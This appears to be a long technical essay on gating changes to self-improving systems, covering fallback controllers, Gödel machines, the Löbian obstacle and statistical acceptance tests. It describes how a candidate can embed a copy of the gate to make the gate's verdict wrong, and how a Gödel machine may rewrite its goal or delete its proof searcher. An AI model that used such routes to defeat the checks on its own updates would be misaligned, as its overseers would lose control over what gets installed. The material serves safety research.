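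For the two steering modules, we can measure the size of a swing by W = v² + 0.2xv + kx², where k is the value for the module in charge. While one module stays in charge, W shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.2t). A switch from gentle to firm raises k from 1 to 4, which can multiply W by up to 4.03, and a switch back never increases W. A round trip that takes t seconds therefore multiplies W by at most 4.03e^(−0.2t), which is less than 1 if t is at least 7 seconds. The swings must die out if each module stays in charge for at least 3.5 seconds. In the unstable example, a round trip took 2.3 seconds.

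A governor can also limit the average rate of switching. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching among stable linear systems is stable if the number of switches in any period of length t is at most N₀ + t/τ, for a large enough τ. The constant N₀ allows occasional bursts of quick switches if slower periods make up for them. In the steering example, an average of just over 3.5 seconds between switches would also be enough, but in some systems a period that is long enough as a strict minimum is too short as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025) give a counterexample of this kind in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

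A minimum dwell time must never delay an emergency stop. If the governor had to leave a learned module in charge for 3.5 seconds, the robot would travel 7 metres at 2 m/s before the brake could act. The governor should be able to switch to the fallback at any moment and apply the dwell time only before switching back. The calculation for the steering modules allows this, because it depends on the total time of a full switching cycle. The governor could switch to the firm module at any time if it then kept that module in charge for just over seven seconds.

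The other common remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using different thresholds for switching in each direction. At its top speed, Phan and colleagues' rover switches to the fallback if its next move would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It switches back to the network only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. With a single threshold, the rover might switch back to the network, make the same approach and return to the fallback a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such chatter can wear out motors and make a ride unpleasant.

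Hysteresis can also be applied to controllers' performance, so that a new controller must beat the current one by a margin before it takes over. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, designed such a rule for a linear system whose characteristics are partly unknown. They derived a limit on the number of switches in any period and showed that the system stays stable despite bounded noise and small errors in the model.

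### Standards and current uses

Aerospace engineers call this family of methods *run-time assurance*. It appeals to them because testing alone can't establish the reliability they need. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure is one with a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would have to fly for roughly 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

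ASTM International first covered the approach in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). It was meant to help applicants give aviation authorities evidence that a run-time system keeps a drone's complex software within safe limits. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) drops the restriction to unmanned aircraft. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at the design stage, including for commercial components not developed to aerospace standards. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain the reasons for a revision of the standard.

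Similar designs are appearing for ground robots. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) pairs an adaptive controller, such as one trained by reinforcement learning, with a conventional controller that has safety guarantees. A decision module monitors the robot's state and the adaptive controller's proposed actions. The roles of the two controllers have changed little since 2001, although the high-performance controller is now more likely to be a neural network.

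### Systems without a brake

The robot's recoverable set was easy to calculate because it depended only on speed and distance. Hobbs and colleagues say that the usual methods for calculating such sets in advance don't scale well to complex systems with many variables, and often produce a set much smaller than the true one. A smaller set keeps the system safe but gives the learned module less freedom. The rover's rule, for instance, counts the nearest obstacle in any direction. If the warehouse robot used a similar rule, with shelves 0.4 metres away on each side and a check every 0.1 seconds, it could travel at only about 1 m/s. The fourth module would then lose much of the speed that the governor approved it for.

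A better fallback can enlarge the set. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2013) describe a Simplex design for networked systems in which engineers choose the fallback for its large stable region. Another option is to simulate the fallback's manoeuvre from the current state at every check and confirm that it ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill. This avoids calculating the whole set, but prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

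All of these methods depend on an accurate model. If a heavy load halved the robot's braking rate to 1 m/s², the correct limit for checks every 0.1 seconds would be 2.41 metres. A governor that still used 1.31 metres could let the robot hit an obstacle at about 1.5 m/s. The governor also needs an accurate estimate of the robot's position. In a laboratory where model cars had been colliding, Crenshaw changed the vision system to report a confidence level for each car's position, so that other software could stop any car whose position was uncertain.

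For software agents, the main difficulty is finding a fallback at all. Sha gives a working example in which a fast but unverified program sorts a list. The system lets the program rearrange the items but not alter them, and checks that the result is in order. If the program is wrong or too slow, a simple, verified program sorts the list instead. This works because the system can check the answer before anyone uses it and has a slower method that is known to be correct.

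Few of the tasks people give language-model agents are like this. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable, and no fallback can recall an email once someone has read it. Refusing to act isn't always safe either. In an example from Jahn and colleagues, a therapy chatbot wrongly did nothing when a patient said he would hurt himself. Designers of language-model agents, unlike those of the artificial pancreas, usually have no model that predicts how much harm an action will eventually cause.

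Designers can sometimes create a fallback by changing the task. For example, an agent could work on a copy of a database while the original stays in service, and a short program could switch to the copy only after checking that every record is present. Until the switch, the governor can stop the agent at any time without harming the original. The switch may still be hard to reverse once customers have started using the copy.

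## Requiring a proof before a change is installed

A fallback controller limits the damage a bad module can do, but some changes are hard to reverse. A governor could require a mathematical proof before it installs such a change. Unlike tests, which cover only a sample of situations, a proof can cover every situation its assumptions allow.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design of this kind. A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it. It starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite and a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

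Every proof starts from axioms, statements that the machine accepts without proof. Besides the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, the Gödel machine has axioms about

- its hardware, such as how each instruction changes the memory
- its own initial code
- its environment, including which responses are possible and how likely they are
- rewards and costs, including the cost of computing
- its utility function, which defines the goal.

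The utility is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the last step and E is the expected value. Before making a rewrite, the machine must prove that

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof and handing over control take time. If too little time remains, the machine doesn't switch.

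If the machine doesn't switch, the proof searcher keeps running and may find something better, so the right-hand side includes the value of all the rewrites the machine might find later. An accepted rewrite must be better than waiting for any of them, which is what Schmidhuber means by calling it globally optimal. A much better program may still exist, but the searcher would take too long to find it or could never prove its value.

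The machine can prove that a change is worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a frequently used subroutine is worth a brief interruption. Harder proofs could take far too long to find. The initial searcher tries proof-generating programs in phases, and in phase i it gives a program with assigned probability P up to 2ⁱP steps. If each instruction halves the probability, a program of 10 instructions gets 1,024 steps in phase 20, which takes at most about a million steps. A program of 100 instructions gets 1,024 steps only in phase 110, which could last 40 million billion years at a billion steps a second. The machine may replace the searcher with a faster one only after finding a proof that the replacement is worthwhile.

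### A proof of usefulness

Suppose the warehouse robot is a Gödel machine whose utility function awards 1 point per delivery and deducts 100 points for hitting a person. A new module would add 20 deliveries a day but cause an extra collision every ten days. The robot would correctly prove that the module raises utility by 20 − 10 = 10 points a day, and would install it. The proof would be even easier if the utility function left out collisions. Proving that a change raises utility therefore shows that it is safe only to the extent that the utility function measures safety. A designer who doesn't want to trade injuries for deliveries could require a second proof that the module doesn't raise the risk of a collision.

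The proof also depends on the axioms. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes they are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction, but consistent axioms can still be false. For example, if the axioms include an outdated braking rate, the robot can correctly derive a stopping distance that is too short.

No part of the software is permanently protected, not even the proof searcher. The machine may change its utility function if it proves that the new one is better by the standards of the old one, so it tends to keep a mistaken goal, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does. Schmidhuber also describes environments that give the most reward for repeating one simple action as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher that limited which changes it could install.

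### The Löbian obstacle

A proof-based governor also has trouble approving a successor that works the same way. Suppose the warehouse's governor, Version 1, installs a change only if it finds a proof in a formal system T that the change is safe. The proposer offers Version 2, which applies the same rule with T but searches for proofs faster.

Version 2 looks at least as trustworthy as Version 1. But before installing it, Version 1 must prove that every change Version 2 makes will be safe. It can't examine those changes in advance, because Version 2 is useful precisely for finding proofs that Version 1 would miss. It knows only that Version 2 will install a change c if T proves that c is safe. So it needs to prove, in T, that

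if T proves that c is safe, then c is safe.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that T can prove this only if T can already prove that c is safe. To cover every possible change, T would have to prove them all safe, including one that disconnects the brakes. A system that proves only true statements can't prove that such a change is safe, so Version 1 must reject Version 2. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the *Löbian obstacle* in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", which can approve successors built on the same pattern as themselves.

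The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let P be "change c is safe", and suppose T can prove "if T proves P, then P". Gödel's methods allow logicians to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose T proves L. T can then also prove that it proves L, and by the meaning of L these two facts give P. So if T proves L, T proves P.
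2. By assumption, if T proves P, then P is true. So if T proves L, then P is true.
3. Step 2 is the sentence L, and T can carry out the reasoning that led to it. So T proves L.
4. T can confirm that it has proved L. Together with step 2, this proves P.

The argument does not depend on what change c does. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates the danger with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If a system could prove "if I can prove the hypothesis, then it is true", it could prove the hypothesis even if it were false.

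The obstacle is also relevant to Gödel machines. Schmidhuber argues that a proof of one rewrite also covers the later rewrites that follow from it. This may be right for any rewrite the machine accepts, but it doesn't show that the machine can find such a proof when the new code will also act on proofs. Löb's theorem is a reason to expect that it often can't.

### Ways round the obstacle

One way around this problem is to give each version a weaker proof system than the last. Let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A governor that uses T₁₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉. But each successor can prove less than the version before it, and the tenth uses T₀, which leaves no weaker system in the sequence for an eleventh.

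Some of the more obvious repairs fail. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting the system express statements about truth as well as proof. If this notion of truth covers the new statements too, it produces a contradiction, and if it covers only the old ones, it doesn't help with reasoning in the enlarged system. Deleting every reference to provability when deciding which actions a theorem permits also fails, because it can turn true statements into false ones. For example, it is true that if arithmetic proves that it can't prove 0 = 1, then it can prove 0 = 1. Without the references to proof, this becomes "if 0 is not 1, then 0 is 1", which is false.

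Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the problem either, because Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard assumptions about knowledge and belief lead to a contradiction through the same obstacle, and it offers two alternative logics that avoid the contradiction but give up some of those assumptions. A working governor would need much more than a consistent logic, including useful axioms about its software and surroundings.

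The successors that matter most may be the hardest to assess. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares want a system to reason reliably about its future versions, even if those versions are far more intelligent. The system couldn't check such a successor's decisions by working them out in advance.

For many governors, the simplest solution is to keep the proof checker fixed. A reader commenting on *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 appeal for help with research on tiling agents, proposes accepting a "fixed meta level" and letting only the rest of the system become very powerful. Version 2 could then search for proofs while Version 1 continued to check them. This wouldn't slow the system down much, since checking a proof is usually far quicker than finding one, but the system could never improve its rules for judging proofs. The warehouse robot's fourth module avoids the obstacle because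 it steers the robot and doesn't approve changes. The governor can prove something about its speed without first proving that the governor's own proof system is trustworthy.

### A candidate that depends on the verdict

*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows a broader limit that applies to automatic gates whether or not they use proofs. The paper treats the incumbent and the candidate as computer programs. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate must always reach a verdict, and should ideally accept every candidate that scores higher than the incumbent and no others.

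Suppose the incumbent scores 0. The proposer writes a candidate that contains a copy of the gate. When the candidate runs, it first uses the copy to find out what the gate decides about it, and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

| Gate's verdict | Candidate's output | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0, no better than the incumbent | False commit |
| Reject | 1, better than the incumbent | Missed improvement |

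The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects the candidate. The candidate needs access to its own code to query the gate about itself, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program with this access exists. The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as one achievable behaviour scores higher than another.

A gate can avoid all false commits by rejecting every change, or avoid missing any improvement by accepting every change. Requiring a proof is a more useful compromise. Such a gate makes no false commits if its proof system is sound, but it must miss infinitely many real improvements. A program could in principle list every improvement that has a proof, but no program can list all the real ones, since some are improvements only because the incumbent never stops running, and no general method can confirm that a program never stops.

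Randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate tosses coins and always finishes, accepting every real improvement with probability at least two-thirds and any other candidate with probability at most one-third. Another program could then work through all the possible tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the candidate if that probability was at least a half. That program would be a perfect gate without any randomness, which the first result rules out.

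The paper also considers a program that only has to find one improvement among a series of proposals, without judging each one correctly. Such a program also fails, because the series can consist of one candidate that reacts to the search's result and endless copies of the incumbent. Hiding the gate's code makes a candidate that defeats it harder to build, but such a candidate still exists. A proposer can also learn to predict a hidden gate from its past verdicts. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a fixed program, but this doesn't show that people would judge the candidates correctly.

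Most of the mathematics is old. According to the paper, its result about a single gate is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which established that no program can decide any non-trivial question about the behaviour of all programs. The paper's contributions include the explicit trap and the extension to searching. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a gate will often be wrong about ordinary proposals.

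### Limits that make the question decidable

A gate can avoid the trap by limiting how many proposals it tests and how long each candidate may run. Suppose it tests at most 100 proposals, allowing the proposer up to a million steps to produce each one and the candidate up to a million steps to run. The gate can try them in turn, which takes at most about 200 million steps, and accept the first that beats the incumbent within the limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that such a search always finishes, never accepts a candidate that doesn't improve the time-limited score, and finds an improvement if there is one among the proposals.

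The candidate that contains a copy of the gate is now harmless. Running the copy takes more than a million steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can differ each time, provided the gate can calculate them before it starts.

The same approach works for a robot in a simulated environment if the numbers of steps, actions and observations are finite and the simulator has exact probabilities and rewards. But it may be far too slow. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, the gate may have to check 10²⁰ histories. In practice it would have to test a sample, so its verdict would no longer be certain.

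Even an exact answer covers only behaviour within the limit. The paper constructs a series of programs that get steadily worse while their time-limited score improves. With ten tasks, three of the versions look like this:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After one change | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
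| After five changes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each change speeds up one slow answer and breaks another. The gate accepts every change because it already counts slow answers as failures, so it does not register the broken one as a loss. This involves no deception by the candidates. The paper recommends retesting periodically with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost answers.

### Proofs about real modules

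The impossibility results concern programs that may run forever and compute anything a computer can. Most of the robot's modules are much simpler. A fixed steering network performs the same number of calculations for every camera image, so it always finishes, and it is too small to run a copy of the gate. A software agent that can execute code is closer to the programs in the theorems, but a governor can still limit its running time and permissions.

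Engineers can already prove some narrow properties, such as those guaranteed for the router mask, the braking controller and the hot-water tank's shield. None of these proofs requires understanding what a large network has learned.

For a small network, a checker can sometimes prove a limit on the output. Suppose a toy network receives a crowding measurement c between 0 and 1 and sets the robot's speed, in metres per second, to

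max(0, c) + max(0, 1 − c).

The speed is always 1, and the designer wants a proof that it never exceeds 1.5. A simple checker calculates the largest value of each of the speed's two terms separately. Each can reach 1, so the checker's upper limit for the speed is 2, and the proof fails. If the checker splits the input range in half, the terms can reach at most 0.5 and 1 in the lower half, and 1 and 0.5 in the upper half. The upper limit is then 1.5 in both halves, and the proof succeeds.

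This checker never approves a false limit, but it may reject a true one if it doesn't split the range finely enough. Splitting soon requires a lot of computation, since halving the range of each of 50 inputs produces about a million billion cases. Some other verifiers use a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes.

Proofs about perception are also harder because they require a mathematical description of what the system must recognize. A checker can prove that the robot slows down whenever a distance reading is below 2 metres. To prove that it slows down for every person in a wheelchair, the checker would need a mathematical description of every camera image that shows such a person, and nobody has one.

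When designers do know the structure of a problem, they can prove much more from very few tests. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, studies a system that learns a rule by questioning a teacher and must determine when it can safely stop. Suppose an alarm uses some of three sensors and sounds when an odd number of the ones it uses are on. The real rule uses sensors 1 and 2. The system asks about each pair of sensors and learns that the alarm is silent when only 1 and 2 are on, but sounds for the other two pairs. A rule that uses only sensor 3 would give the same three answers.

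The third question was wasted because its answer followed from the first two. In Lu's design, a protected checker would reject that question and ask about sensor 1 alone, which determines the rule for every possible input. The system may rewrite the part that suggests questions any number of times, because the checker passes only questions that add information. In experiments with 8 to 16 features, a learner that asked the right questions identified the rule exactly in every trial, using one question per feature. A learner that had to wait for informative cases identified the rule in 4.83% of trials when only 1% of the cases came from the full range of inputs.

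Lu also proves that no program can work out the structure that makes this possible from arbitrary code. Somebody has to supply that structure or restrict the system to a language in which it is known. A governor could impose such a restriction by letting the proposer adjust a speed table but not submit arbitrary programs.

The proposer could also write the proofs. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that if every self-modification had to come with a proof, engineers could prove properties of the whole system even as it changed. She sees recent progress in verification and language models as a reason to try this. A language model may write a wrong proof, but the governor relies only on the proof checker, which can be small and fixed. People must still make sure that the proved statement is the one they care about.

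For most changes to learned systems, nobody has the axioms that a useful proof would need. A proof that the fourth module will cause fewer collisions would require an accurate mathematical model of how people move around a warehouse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates. A governor can combine the two by requiring a proof that the module never exceeds its speed limit and testing whether it drives better than the current one.

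## Testing a change before it is installed

When a gate can't require proof that a candidate is better, it has to rely on test results. Most self-improving agents score the candidate on a small validation set and install it if it scores higher than the current version.

### Keeping whatever scores higher

Suppose the warehouse robot's proposer trains 100 new modules, and each finishes 70% of trips on time, the same as the incumbent. The gate tests each module on the same 40 recorded routes. If luck affects each module independently, the best of the 100 will finish about 35 of the 40 trips on time, or 87%. The gate will install that module and record a gain of 17 points, but this is a false commit because the robot is no better than before. The highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate, a problem decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

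Reusing the 40 routes makes this worse. The next candidate has to beat a lucky score, so the candidates that succeed tend to be ones that happen to suit these routes. A proposer that receives the scores can also learn the routes' peculiarities. A larger validation set only delays the problem, because halving the noise takes four times as many routes, while the number of comparisons keeps growing.

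ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, measured the effect on small language models that solved school mathematics problems. A second model suggested one edit to the system prompt in each round, and the gate kept any edit that raised the score on the same 40 problems. The answers varied from run to run, and no large improvement was available. A separate set of 120 problems, which the gate never saw, showed afterwards whether each edit had helped:

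| Model size | Commits per run | False commits | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |

The loss of accuracy is clear only for the smallest model. Each model was run only three times, and for the middle-sized one the spread between runs was 7 points, more than twice the average loss. But all three models kept rewriting their prompts when they had little or nothing to gain.

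### Choosing on one set of data and testing on another

A remedy predates language-model agents. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm that separates choosing a candidate from testing it. The user sets a minimum performance, typically that of the policy now in use, and an acceptable probability of error, δ. The algorithm puts a fifth of the recorded data into a training set and the rest into a test set. It searches the training set for the most promising policy and uses the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on that policy's performance. It returns the policy if the bound reaches the minimum, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

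The algorithm tests only one policy because each additional test can raise the chance of approving a bad one. If it tested two policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance of approving at least one bad policy could be as high as 10%.

The recorded data come from old policies, so the algorithm must estimate how a new one would have performed. It uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded trips that the new policy would have been more likely to make than the old one. For example, if the robot now takes a shortcut on 10% of its trips and the new policy would take it on 30%, each recorded trip through the shortcut counts three times. Each trip by the other route counts 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 times.

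Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a small grid world, a standard problem of driving a car out of a valley, and a model of online advertising built from a large company's data. On the car problem, the strictest version improved the policy with 900 recorded attempts, or 400 with extra protection against overfitting. A version using an approximate confidence bound needed as few as 50. The algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time on the car problem and never on the other two, although the researchers had allowed 5%.

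In these experiments, the algorithm ran repeatedly and reused old test data in later rounds, even though earlier test results had influenced the later candidates. The researchers accepted the resulting small bias in return for more data. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. The 2015 paper gave 2δ as the limit on the probability of at least one error in k rounds. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the limit to kδ. With δ = 5%, this limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so a robot that tests a new module every night has no guarantee after 20 nights.

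In 2019, Thomas and other researchers presented a broader family of methods called Seldonian algorithms. The user defines the behaviour to avoid, and the algorithm must keep the probability of returning a solution with that behaviour below a chosen level. For the warehouse robot, the designer could set separate limits on near-collisions and late deliveries, so that faster trips could not make up for more near-collisions. The algorithm may return no solution when the evidence is too weak.

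### An error budget for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, proposed a gate for systems that go on changing. It replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and gives the whole run one *error budget*, the total probability of a false commit that the designer will accept. The gate works as follows:

1. The proposer suggests candidates and may compare them on development data as often as it likes.
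2. The governor picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the score, the method of drawing test cases and the statistical test.
3. The governor numbers the attempt and reserves part of the error budget for it before anyone sees a result.
4. The governor runs both versions on the same freshly drawn test cases. If the candidate passes at the reserved error level, the governor checks that it is about to install the version it tested, then commits it. Otherwise it keeps the incumbent.
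5. The governor records the result and the spending, even if the attempt failed or stopped early. The proposer continues from whichever version is now in service.

A failed attempt still uses up part of the testing allowance, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The evaluator, the test data and the record of how much allowance has been used must all be out of the candidate's reach. A proposal to change any of them needs a separate argument, because passing a test under the old rule does not authorise a new rule.

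The guarantee is that the probability of even one false commit in the whole run is at most δ. To prove it, let αₖ be the part of the budget reserved for attempt k. If a candidate is no better than the incumbent, a valid test passes it with probability at most αₖ, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The probability that attempt k ends in a false commit is therefore also at most αₖ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule called the union bound. So

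P(at least one false commit) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

One way to divide the budget δ is to give attempt k the amount αₖ = δ/[k(k+1)]. Since 1/[k(k+1)] = 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first n amounts add up to δ(1 − 1/(n+1)), which is less than δ however long the run lasts. If δ is 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. The attempts don't have to be independent, so the proposer may learn from earlier failures.

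If the objective also stays the same, there is at least a 95% probability that every accepted change improves the system's expected score. But a gate that rejected every change would satisfy the same guarantee, so designers also need to know how many real improvements the gate accepts.

### How much evidence a test needs

Suppose each trip scores 1 if the robot arrives on time and 0 if it doesn't, and a candidate raises the share of punctual trips by μ. Wu and colleagues show that a simple fixed-size test will accept the candidate with probability at least 1 − β if the number of paired trips n satisfies

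n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

For an 80% chance of acceptance, β is 0.2. With δ = 0.05 divided as above, the formula gives these numbers of pairs:

| True gain | First attempt | Tenth attempt | Hundredth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 51,000 | 82,000 | 113,000 |
| 0.05 | 8,100 | 13,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.10 | 2,000 | 3,300 | 4,500 |

The number of pairs needed depends far more on the size of the gain than on the number of earlier attempts. Halving the gain quadruples the number of pairs, while going from the first attempt to the hundredth only about doubles it. One robot making 300 trips a day would need 340 days to drive 51,000 routes with both versions, so a gate meant to detect small gains would need a simulator or a large fleet.

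These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary, because the formula allows for the noisiest possible results. Often the two versions do equally well on most routes. If the candidate wins on 3.5% of all routes, loses on 1.5% and ties on the rest, its gain is again 0.02. A test that counts only wins and losses would then need roughly 1,000 pairs at the first attempt.

Stopping a test early can save effort, but repeatedly checking a fixed-size test and stopping at the first favourable result produces more errors than its stated level allows. An *anytime-valid* test allows any number of checks. One such test works like a betting game that starts with 1 unit of money. Each time either the candidate or the incumbent succeeds where the other fails, the test bets half its money on the candidate. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the candidate is no better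 than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and by Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The gate can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

Eight straight wins are enough for that, since 1.5⁸ = 25.6. Under the error budget above, the money would have to reach 40 at the first attempt, which takes ten straight wins, and 2,200 at the tenth attempt, which takes 19.

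### Experiments with the Statistical Gödel Machine

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program that estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into strips. Each proposed change altered the number of strips, and the score was the share of 36 problems that the program solved accurately enough. The researchers could calculate every setting's true score, so they knew which commits were false. They ran each rule 2,000 times for 40 rounds:

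| Rule | Runs with a false commit | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight quick comparisons only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Further test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Further test with error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The gate with the error budget needed about nine times as many comparisons as the quick rule and ended less than two points higher. Testing each candidate at 5%, without a budget for the whole run, worked just as well and used slightly fewer comparisons. When the researchers required more accurate answers, none of the three methods made a false commit, and all ended with the same score. The quick rule used 320 comparisons per run, while the other two used 859 and 1,021. The experiment supports careful testing when the accuracy requirement is lower, but it doesn't show any benefit from the budget.

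In four simulated settings with a mixture of helpful, useless and harmful changes, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false commit to 0.15–0.20%, compared with 3.35–3.95% when the gate tested each candidate at 5%. But the system with the budget ended with lower utility in all four settings. In one setting, where the largest available gain was 0.10, it accepted an average of 0.32 helpful changes per run instead of 1.30, and its final utility was 0.031 instead of 0.121. Nearly all the false commits it avoided were changes that had no effect, so avoiding them prevented very little harm.

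The gate missed these improvements partly because it bet too much of its money each time for such small gains, and partly because each test was limited to 512 observations. At the tenth attempt, the test had a 4.6% chance of detecting a gain of 0.10, and even the best possible test would have had only a 14.6% chance.

The third experiment trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each round, the proposer trained three copies of the current model at different learning rates and chose the one that did best on development images. The gate then drew 25,000 test images at random from a separate pool. In the first round, the candidate was right and the incumbent wrong on 3,941 draws, and the reverse was true on 954. The gate committed the candidate for this gain of 11.9 points. The second candidate was 0.4 points better than the incumbent on the development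 images, but on the new test draws it was right and the incumbent wrong 401 times, and the reverse was true 405 times, so the gate kept the incumbent.

In a final check on 12,804 other images, the original model scored 65.4%, and the committed and rejected models both scored 77.4%. The run shows that the whole procedure works in practice, including training the second round from the committed model. But two attempts are too few to measure how often the gate makes mistakes, and an ordinary 5% test would have led to the same two decisions.

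In the current version of the paper, Wu and colleagues withdraw support from several earlier results. They now describe an older 40-round ImageNet-100 run, which adopted changes in rounds 6 and 21, as exploratory. They no longer count gains on the image set CIFAR-10 or in a simulated moon-landing game as certified, because the lower confidence bounds shown for them were negative. For another image set, CIFAR-100, they report an average gain of 1.54 points in matched pairs and explain that the earlier figure of 5.51 came from a different comparison.

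### Why the acceptances may run out

A gate with a fixed error budget may eventually stop accepting changes. Wu and colleagues prove this for tests in which a limited amount of new evidence can favour a good candidate only by a limited factor. Call the factor C. If the test accepts a useless candidate with probability at most αₖ, it can accept a good one with probability at most Cαₖ. Adding up all the attempts gives

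expected number of acceptances ≤ C(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …) ≤ Cδ.

Suppose each test consists of eight trials that the candidate either wins or loses. A useless candidate wins all eight with probability 1/256, and a perfect one always wins all eight, so C is at most 256. With δ = 0.05, the gate accepts at most 12.8 changes on average, even if it runs forever and every candidate is perfect.

With 512 trials per test, C can be as large as 2⁵¹², so the limit is far too high to be useful for predicting when a real system would stop. The theorem also doesn't cover tests that keep growing longer without limit. A designer who keeps the tests the same size can't avoid this limit by starting a new budget every year, because the guarantee would no longer hold for the whole run.

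### Controlling errors one candidate at a time

ZayxShawn's own gate uses the betting test but gives every candidate the same 5% error level, so the guarantee covers each decision separately. If the proposer submitted 100 useless candidates, the gate could wrongly commit an average of five and still meet its specification.

In one experiment, ZayxShawn added an instruction to the prompt that badly hurt the agent's mathematics, so the only large improvement available was to delete it. With the 1.5-billion-weight model, the keep-if-higher rule averaged 3.4 commits per run, and 42% of them were false. The betting gate made only the correct commit in each run and used 1,712 evaluations instead of 2,080. Each rule raised accuracy by 57 points. With the 3-billion-weight model, the average gain was 74 points with the betting gate and 54 with the keep-if-higher rule, whose results varied widely over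 the five runs.

A fixed-size paired test matched the betting gate's decisions and gains in these experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring strong evidence. Stopping early mainly reduced the number of evaluations. The gate also missed some real progress when the added instruction did less damage, recovering 14 points of accuracy compared with 18 for the keep-if-higher rule.

In the runs with no large improvement available, the gate made at most one commit in three runs of each model, and accuracy stayed within about a point of the starting level. But this gate would have been slow to accept any change, because a candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses. With 40 validation problems, each used once, that requires an observed gain of at least 20 points.

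ZayxShawn argues that a correction for the whole run is unnecessary, and reports that one such correction was so cautious that it sometimes missed the large improvement. Wu and colleagues' simulations give this view some support. Skipping the correction is reasonable when a false commit only wastes effort, but less so when one bad module can injure someone. Even the guarantee for a single decision assumes that the validation problems are fresh evidence about the candidate. If earlier results on the same problems influenced the proposal, the bets may no longer be fair, and the experiments can't rule out such errors in longer runs.

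### Losses hidden by an average

A candidate can raise the average score while failing at tasks the current module handles. Suppose one candidate gains 8 routes that the current module fails and loses none. Another gains 28 but loses 20 that the current module completes. Both complete 8 more routes in total, so a gate that checks only the average score treats them the same.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, designed a gate that counts wins and losses separately. If w is the number of wins and ℓ the number of losses, a candidate passes only if

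- w is greater than λℓ, where λ sets how many wins the designer requires for each loss
- wins outnumber losses by more than chance would easily explain
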